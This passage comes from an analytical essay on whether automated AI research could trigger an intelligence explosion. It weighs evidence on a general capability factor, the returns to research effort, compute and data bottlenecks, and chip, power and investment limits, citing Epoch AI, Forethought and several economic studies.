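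Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a more direct test using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The first combination accounted for about half of the variation, and its main benchmarks, from coding to graduate-level science questions, all had positive weights. The second was of borderline statistical significance, and the rest looked like noise. Models scored high on the second combination if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness".

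Ho and colleagues' equation accounts for more of the variation in scores, about 86 per cent, but some of that is because hard tests produce low scores. Half is therefore a better estimate of how much of the difference between models a single quantity can describe. Even that could be too high, since Epoch had to fill in missing scores from similar models.

Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding without its models also becoming exceptional at mathematics. It considers the heavy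 spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

Chalmers's argument works only if G stays correlated with other abilities while AI systems are improving G as fast as they can. The benchmark data come from years in which developers were trying to improve nearly everything at once, so they cannot show whether the correlation would hold when systems focus on G. Directly increasing one of two correlated quantities may not increase the other, as when a child gains weight by eating more cake but doesn't grow taller.

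### An acceleration without a scale

Cunningham and colleagues show that part of the case for an explosion holds even if intelligence is not a single quantity. They divide AI capability into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which contribute to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is the same as before, except that it applies to narrow capability rather than general capability.

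The condition doesn't even require a correct scale for narrow capability. In the earlier invented example, the elasticity from efficiency to capability was 0.8 and the elasticity from capability to further improvements was 0.5, giving a product of 0.4. If researchers measured capability by the square of the old score, the first elasticity would double to 1.6 and the second would halve to 0.25, so the product would still be 0.4. The units cancel because capability is only an intermediate step between efficiency and further gains in efficiency. Engineers can measure efficiency itself in computing power.

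Growth in broad capabilities may not accelerate even if algorithmic progress does. It accelerates only if the strength of the research loop plus a second term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, exceeds 1. The superelasticity is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to efficiency when efficiency rises by one per cent. If the loop has a strength of 1.16 and the superelasticity is −0.3, the total is 0.86. The laboratory's algorithms would then improve faster and faster, while its systems' abilities elsewhere grew by a smaller percentage each year.

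This could happen if progress in other fields, such as medicine, depended on data that the laboratory did not have. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration might well extend to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and could later spread to the remaining tasks. Broad superintelligence could plausibly arise this way, but the feedback loop alone does not guarantee it.

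Whether broad capabilities are accelerating also depends on the scale, because capabilities are now the final result and the choice of scale no longer cancels out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining them by economic value. The later part of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* agrees that money is probably the least bad measure, though the price customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, not how much more capable the model is.

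### Evidence that would settle the question

The history of temperature measurement suggests what a real scale of intelligence would require. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers made with them give different measurements of the same temperature difference. Scientists resolved this by improving their theories and instruments together. An equivalent for AI would be a law that related capability to something with natural units, such as computing power, and under which very different tests gave the same size for each advance. The smooth relationship between computing power and a language model's prediction error is a possible start, but nobody knows how to convert prediction error into skill at anything else.

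It is easier to test whether capability is one quantity or many. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that models have not practised and checking whether it follows the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, but an experiment inside a laboratory would avoid this problem. Researchers could take two copies of one model and give both the same amount of further training, one on AI research alone and the other on a wide mixture of work. They could then test both on skills that neither had practised, such as negotiating a contract or interpreting a medical scan. If the specialist gained about as much as the generalist, that would be good evidence for one underlying ability. If the specialist improved only at research and coding, even a very rapid acceleration in AI research would leave most other abilities to improve at their own pace.

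## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

An acceleration confined to AI research would still have to outpace the growing difficulty of that research. The best-known measurements of rising research difficulty come from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), progress per researcher fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which means it halved roughly every decade. Chips kept improving at the old pace because companies kept hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a broad range of other cases, and the blog Nintil cites a follow-up that extends it beyond the United States.

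The chip figures Thorstad used against Bostrom are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If every doubling of density had also doubled research effort, chip progress would have accelerated rapidly. Progress didn't accelerate that way because denser chips by themselves did little of the research.

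In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator on the chip study asks why anyone should treat exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, and he isn't surprised that doubling such a density takes more people than the first doubling did. His objection to the word "harder" is fair, since each researcher now adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971. But a feedback loop depends on how doublings of effort compare with doublings of density, and the objection doesn't affect that comparison.

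### When a fully automated loop accelerates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from a standard equation by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of a technology $A$, which here is algorithmic efficiency. $I$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, doubling $A$ halves the growth rate for the same research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much a larger workforce helps at any one time. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but $\lambda$ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The return to research is $r = \lambda/\beta$.

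Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so $I$ grows in proportion to $A$. Replacing $I$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $k$ is another constant. Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate: the larger workforce multiplies it by $2^{\lambda}$, and the harder problems divide it by $2^{\beta}$. Progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if $r$ is greater than 1.

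If the number of researchers stays fixed instead, the growth rate falls whenever $\beta$ is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues hold labour fixed when they report that historical estimates for software, including those of Erdil and his co-authors, fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. The same estimates could still pass the test for a loop in which better software supplies more labour, so the apparent contradiction in the literature comes from different assumptions about labour.

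In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to a 1,024-fold gain | Months for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 70 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 90 | 179 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 | Never ends |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 363 | Never ends |

With exponents of 1.2 and 1, the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. The whole series adds up to $12/(1-2^{-0.2})$, or about 93 months. With exponents of 0.7 and 1, the second doubling takes 14.8 months, the third takes 18.2, and a thousandfold gain takes 30 years.

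The two rows with an $r$ of 1.2 show that $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between the exponents determines how quickly it does so. Even with exponents of 1.2 and 1, efficiency must improve 100,000-fold before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. With 0.6 and 0.5, it must improve ten-billion-fold. An $r$ slightly above 1 therefore meets the mathematical condition for acceleration, but the software might reach its limits before progress is fast enough for people to recognise it as an explosion.

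This idealised calculation assumes that humans cause no delays, that both exponents stay constant, that experiments and training runs keep pace with the researchers, and that efficiency can rise forever. No laboratory will complete infinitely many doublings in 93 months, but the calculation is useful for estimating whether the feedback loop initially makes progress speed up or slow down.

### What the historical estimates rest on

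The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, as with chips above. This works when both grow at steady exponential rates. Erdil and colleagues compare it with linear regression and two methods of their own, which allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. They apply these methods to American productivity, computer chess and several other kinds of software.

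Chess provides unusually clean data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, received frequent updates between 2013 and 2024, and anyone can test how much less computing power each version needs to play as well as an earlier one. But the data include a large jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. Much of that gain is arguably due to researchers outside chess, who had spent years developing neural networks for other purposes.

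This makes it hard to decide whose effort to count. The count could include only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In an invented example, efficiency grows by 40 per cent a year, the number of chess programmers by 50 per cent and the wider field by 10 per cent. A fully automated loop would fizzle out if $r$ were 0.83, the result of counting only the programmers, but would explode if it were 3.5, the result of counting the wider field. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are largest in new fields, where a small group can grow very fast from a low base. Bloom and his co-authors had a similar problem with the falling price of light, which they left out of their study because they couldn't construct a series covering everything from electric generators to LEDs.

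Spending is also a difficult measure of research effort, because if companies compete for the same few experts, doubling it may mostly raise salaries. It also matters whether $A$, the measure of output, is a performance score, its logarithm or its exponential. Erdil and his co-authors suggest choosing the version that would eventually grow exponentially if effort did. This is sensible, but it requires knowing something about the process before estimating it.

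Their most damaging finding is that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect ($\lambda = 0$). Effort almost certainly matters, but effort and efficiency probably both rise too smoothly for a short data series to separate the effect of more researchers from the passage of time. More sophisticated statistical methods would not solve this, because the data lack the necessary information.

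Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the historical evidence. They argue that the rate at which past research improved AI algorithms suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They also think developers might find ways around slow training runs and expensive experiments. But two of the three 90 per cent ranges for $r$ that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill include values both above and below 1. The central estimates make acceleration somewhat more likely than not under the idealised conditions, but the data are far too weak to rule out a feedback loop that fades.

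### Why the return may change once AI does the research

Even an exact historical value of $r$ would describe a period when humans did the research. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, whereas automation could multiply the research workforce a thousandfold almost at once. The resulting speedup depends on $\lambda$. A thousandfold increase would make progress about 32 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.5, but only about eight times as fast if it is 0.3. No laboratory has experienced an increase of that size, so any value of $\lambda$ used for it is an extrapolation.

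Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of the economic literature by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. One found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and the other found only weakly diminishing returns to having a larger stock of ideas. Together, these findings suggest that both exponents are small, which would leave $r$ uncertain and make any acceleration slow, as in the table's second row. For their simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden treat the returns to parallel labour and the distance to the limits of software as two parameters separate from $r$.

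The ratio of growth rates also becomes a poor estimate of $r$ when automation suddenly speeds up research effort, which is when a good estimate would be most useful. Suppose the true value is 1, and efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. Automation then raises the growth of effort to tenfold a year. Efficiency still only triples at first, because progress takes time to catch up, so the ratio drops to 0.48 even though $r$ is still 1. An observer might wrongly conclude that ideas had suddenly become scarce.

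Historical values of $r$ may also be too high for a laboratory with no new chips, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because some efficiency gains may depend on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until their efficiency matches the available training compute. If training compute is 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect.

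They also have a good reply to this worry. Companies have been looking for methods that work on ever larger computers because they knew those computers were coming. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for different methods and found them. The historical data can't show how productive that search would have been, since nobody had much reason to try it.

AI systems that do research may also be good at different things from people. Cunningham and Manish Shetty have modelled AI research as apple-picking, to capture the common observation that AI agents' contributions quickly run into diminishing returns. An agent that is good at finding easy improvements, the low apples, can progress quickly at first and then stall. But each new generation of AI might reach higher apples. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity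 much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Historical estimates of $r$ leave this possibility out because they are based on human researchers, whose abilities hardly changed over the period.

### The 15 per cent threshold

The condition $r > 1$ assumes that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds one per cent to research effort. Today's laboratories are a long way from that, since people still do much of the work and experiments use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the assumption with two quantities that researchers could in principle measure:

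$$r \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\to\text{effort}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{efficiency}\to\text{capability}} > 1$$

They set $r$ at about 1 because they take algorithmic efficiency and research effort both to have tripled each year. They set the last elasticity at about 6.5, based on how past models' ECI scores relate to the computing power used to train them. In their units, doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

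Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift over 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the uplift would have been more than ninefold.

The elasticity of 6.5 is the best-measured part of the calculation, though it assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. A rough check suggests 6.5 may be a little high. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, an elasticity of 6.5 implies that models should gain 16 to 18 ECI points a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of progress that works out at about 13. An elasticity of 5 would fit that rate better and raise the threshold to 20 per cent.

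The value of $r$ is much less certain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely, partly because some consider only pre-training and others the whole process of building a model. The table changes only that growth rate in the calculation.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Implied $r$ | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
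| 1.5× a year | Gundlach and others, small-scale pre-training | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and others, frontier pre-training | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | Anson Ho and others (2024), pre-training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and others (2025), whole process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | Anson Ho (2026), whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate puts the threshold below 9 per cent, which would reverse the conclusion if the engineers' fourfold uplift were accurate. The estimate of how fast research effort is growing is also partly a guess. Cunningham and his co-authors average the growth of staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. They don't know these shares, and they have no figures for spending on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models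 had risen 100-fold in six months. If such models accounted for 5 per cent of research spending, growth at that pace would reduce $r$ to 0.73 and raise the threshold to 21 per cent, unless efficiency had also started to grow faster.

The elasticity from capability to research effort is the weakest part of the calculation, and Cunningham and his co-authors say they have almost no evidence for it. Even an accurate figure for the engineers' uplift would cover only labour, one of several inputs to research. Self-reports from a wider METR survey of technical workers, which put the uplift at 1.4 to 2 times, would imply only 2 to 4 per cent more research effort per point of capability. The loop would then need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. In a September 2026 guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam similarly estimated that it would have to be roughly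 five to ten times as strong.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made engineers 30 per cent more productive and the next eight had raised the total gain to fourfold, the later gain would be about 15 per cent per point, which is at the threshold. The condition could therefore hold now with the same average. This is a real possibility, because it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all in February 2025, when the 16 points began.

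### A check that does not rely on engineers' impressions

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing elasticity. If one per cent more of an input adds 0.2 per cent to the result, a company that spends well will put about 20 per cent of its budget into that input. Its spending shares therefore show how much it thinks each input matters. Using older research on trading training compute for running costs, they also estimate that one extra ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the gain in total research effort.

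For that gain to reach 15 per cent, running AI researchers would have to take up between half of the budget and slightly more than all of it. Salaries have made up only about a third of the cost of developing models, according to an estimate they cite. If a laboratory replaced its whole staff with AI researchers and spent exactly that third on running them, each ECI point would add 5 to 10 per cent to research effort, which is still below the threshold.

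These figures are uncertain because the value of an ECI point combines two studies, which used different tasks and older models, and because the budget shares would probably change a great deal after full automation. They still help show where the disagreement lies. A gain of 15 to 30 per cent per point, multiplied by 6.5 points, means that one per cent more efficiency is worth one to two per cent more AI labour. The assumption behind $r > 1$, that the automated workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, may therefore be about right or even too cautious. The loop is weaker in Cunningham and his co-authors' calculation mainly because labour is only part of research, so the result depends heavily on how much computing power limits the rest.

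### Garicano and Imas's estimate

In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* in the newsletter Silicon Continent. According to the summary in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

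Their conclusion is plausible, but a rise in the research effort needed per unit of progress is weak support for it. Chips became harder to improve for more than forty years, yet each doubling of effort still returned about five doublings of density. The effort needed also depends on the unit. If each ECI point requires about 17 per cent more effective compute, as the elasticity of 6.5 implies, then the effort per point can rise steadily even when researchers are finding new algorithms as easily as ever. Rising difficulty counts against an explosion only if it outpaces what better AI adds to research effort, and data on effort per unit alone do not show that.

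Smith contrasts their post with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributes most of a recent acceleration to AI, and with Patel's essay comparing AI research to mathematics. Neither was a reply to the post, since METR published its assessment earlier in the month and Patel's essay came out at about the same time. They also address somewhat different questions. AI could be responsible for most of an acceleration in 2026 even if $r$ were below 1, but the acceleration would then fade once laboratories stopped adding chips and staff. Patel argues that AI will become excellent at finding new methods, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the supply of good methods will run down. Smith thinks it is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

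### Data that could narrow the range

AI companies have some of the missing numbers, but outsiders have few reliable figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024. Without those figures, they can't tell how much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely options. Such a record could help outsiders estimate how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, but only if they also know the computing power behind each result, since a bigger training run also lowers perplexity.

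Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would show how fast total research effort is growing. They also suggest a cheap survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but probably the best-informed ones available, because these managers allocate researchers and computing power every week.

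Experiments would be more convincing. A company could measure how much additional researchers contribute by randomly giving some teams more AI labour than others while keeping their computing power the same. This would be cheaper than randomly assigning human researchers, and it would test the kind of labour that matters for an explosion. To measure how fast ideas get harder to find, the company could also keep one team's AI model, computing power and number of agents fixed for a year, and record whether its monthly efficiency gains shrank as the easy improvements ran out. If the gains halved by the time efficiency had doubled, $\beta$ would be about 1. Together, the two experiments would give a value of $r$ for AI researchers without relying on the history of human ones. Both would be affordable with small models, but Gundlach's results suggest that the answer might be wrong for the largest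 models.

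## Whether computing power, data and training time limit the feedback

Automated researchers would need computers to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the supply of computers barely grows. How much that matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for electricity in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. Nordhaus used the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

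Suppose that research effort $R$ is the harmonic mean of labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$:

$$R = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/K}$$

If labour and computing power both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour raises research effort to 1.82 and a hundred times raises it to 1.98, but no amount of labour gets it past 2, because the term $1/K$ stays at 1. A laboratory that added a million highly capable automated researchers but kept its old computers would therefore do less than twice as much research as before.

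The harmonic mean has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and other elasticities give very different ceilings. In the table, compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10× the labour | With 1,000× | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
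| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the last four rows of the table are hard to tell apart. An explosion would multiply a laboratory's labour by far more than that, but the available data come from the smaller increases on the left of the table.

A ceiling on research effort caps the speed of progress, and if ideas keep getting harder to find, progress then slows down again. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that with an elasticity below 1, the loop can explode only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, in which case a fixed staff of humans would produce an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible. With an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but an explosion requires a higher return to research, $r$. If compute carries half the weight, $r$ must exceed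 2 instead of 1, and the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, 1.2 to 1.9, are all below that.

### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The more easily a company can replace employees with compute, the more it should increase its compute per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

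When they measured compute directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more of these large experiments.

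An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 2. But the company's largest models now take 1,000 times as much compute to train. An experiment of that size therefore costs 100 times as much relative to a salary as one on the largest models did before, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. A hundredfold rise in price has cut the quantity only tenfold, which implies an elasticity of 0.5. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies depends on whether researchers need bigger experiments when the leading models get bigger.

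The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the −0.10 mostly reflects how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three.

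The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, calculating the price of compute differently reduced it to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 indicates complements, whereas 2.58 indicates substitutes.

### Whether research could economise on compute

Because there is so little direct evidence, people have borrowed figures from elsewhere. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the organisation describes as a rough note, gives reasons to expect a much higher limit.

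Some of these reasons concern the use of evidence from manufacturing. Studies of manufacturing typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Factories may need years to reorganise around an input that has suddenly become cheap, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

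Forethought also argues that compute matters to researchers only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so a software explosion increases both inputs. A sceptic can answer that developers will use those gains to make the leading models more capable, and that the number of experiments near the size of those models will therefore stay the same. Forethought replies that this number has been falling for a decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of the largest runs that the world could carry out falls by roughly a quarter every year.

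If large experiments were as essential as the −0.10 estimate suggests, progress probably could not have continued through that decline. But the decade also brought many more researchers and small experiments, which may have hidden the shortage's effects. A laboratory with fixed hardware could stop enlarging its leading models for a while and use its efficiency gains to run more experiments, but it would give up some of the capability that is supposed to drive the next round of improvement.

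Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. It infers this range from the maximum possible speed-up, because it finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than about 30-fold. This judgement rests partly on conversations with AI researchers, but it is reasonable to think that superhuman researchers would at least design better experiments and abandon hopeless ones early. On this view, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion from starting, but might end it after software had improved by several orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no extra hardware.

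Some models that produce an intelligence explosion don't include limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

### Progress that appears only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested algorithmic improvements and found that the most valuable ones were worth far more to companies with a lot of compute. The debate so far, though, treats an improvement as worth the same to everyone who uses it.

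Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate by Anson Ho and others that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the transformer itself, they improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested raised the total to about 76. At small scale, these changes therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain.

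They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If this trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be about 350-fold. A corrected rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data would multiply the gain by a further 3.7 at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold in this way, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

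The transformer was a single invention, made in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because companies kept training with more compute. The usual methods count that growth as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a series of increasingly large transformers that all have the same improved design. The series improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with standard transformers, because its advantage over them is always twofold.

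A company whose hardware stopped growing would lose this source of progress. Its automated researchers would have to replace it with real discoveries, which might be harder to recognise, since an idea that works well only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers with fixed hardware would look for methods suited to it. They may be right, but the record of the past decade can't be used as evidence for this.

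The 350-fold figure is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, against 175 billion in GPT-3, and the figure depends on a difference between two slopes. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far longer learning to scale transformers. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the training of reasoning models, which by another estimate is roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Still, the study casts serious doubt on any value of $r$ calculated by treating the whole 22,000-fold gain as the product of research effort.

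### Whether data would run out

Evidence about data is harder to interpret, partly because people use the word to mean very different things. Anson Ho and others concluded in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less data, which would make a shortage less likely. A year later Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress consists of improvements in data. Patel and Han's comparison of public datasets supports Millidge, whereas Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets differ in training efficiency by at most a factor of about three.

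Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, since low-quality text can be removed only once. Data for later training, such as problems to solve and simulated workplaces to practise in, may be easier to expand, and AI systems could help to design it. This kind of training works best where a computer can check the answers, as in much of AI research. It also takes computing power, because a model that learns from its own attempts has to make a great many of them. Expanding the data may therefore leave the software loop limited by computing power instead.

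In other fields, data would remain scarce. Ord notes that training data contain little of what people know but never put into words, or of the context behind particular decisions. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a system that is very intelligent but still poor at work that depends on such knowledge. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how close this limit is, since there are almost no public figures even for what the companies spend on data.

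### Chips, power and money

The world's supply of AI chips is growing, and if it continues to multiply 3.3-fold a year, any limit that compute sets will rise with it. In the harmonic-mean example with abundant AI labour, research effort would grow at the same rate as compute. With an $r$ of 1.2, algorithms would then become about 4.2 times more efficient each year. That would be faster than most estimates of recent progress, but it would be steady exponential growth and would slow down whenever hardware growth did.

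The need for electricity is one reason why hardware growth might slow. If the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year and computation per unit of electricity rose 40 per cent a year, demand for electricity would rise about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would grow to 31 gigawatts in four years.

Local opposition is another constraint on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That total is about a ninth of what forecasters expected the five largest American technology firms to invest in 2026 alone.

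That investment may be the tighter limit. It is about $760 billion, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP, and forecasters expected it to be twice the 2025 figure. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach about a third of GDP by 2030. Compute can grow faster than spending while chips keep getting cheaper, but if spending levels off, compute will grow much more slowly than it has recently.

Revenue from AI could fund some of this growth. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates inside individual companies and could in principle sustain an acceleration without any new algorithms. For that to happen, each doubling of compute would have to more than double the revenue available to buy more. On their figures, AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year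 while training compute has grown four- to fivefold, so each doubling of training compute has gone with only about 0.7 of a doubling in revenue. Even that overstates the effect of compute, because better algorithms earned part of the revenue. Investors have covered the difference, and how long they continue to do so depends on what they expect, not on what models can do today.

The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop. A company can use a better training method almost at once, but data centres and chip factories take years to plan and build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI helps to manufacture more of them. Ord expects that replacing the present method of printing the most advanced chips would take decades, though AI might shorten that.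 These loops are too slow to drive an explosion lasting a few months, but they could restart one that had stalled for lack of compute.

### Generation time

Some delays would remain even with ample chips. A large training run can take three months or more. If researchers double the efficiency of training, a company can train an equally good model in six weeks or a better one in three months, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that use such gains to shorten each successive training run, but they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

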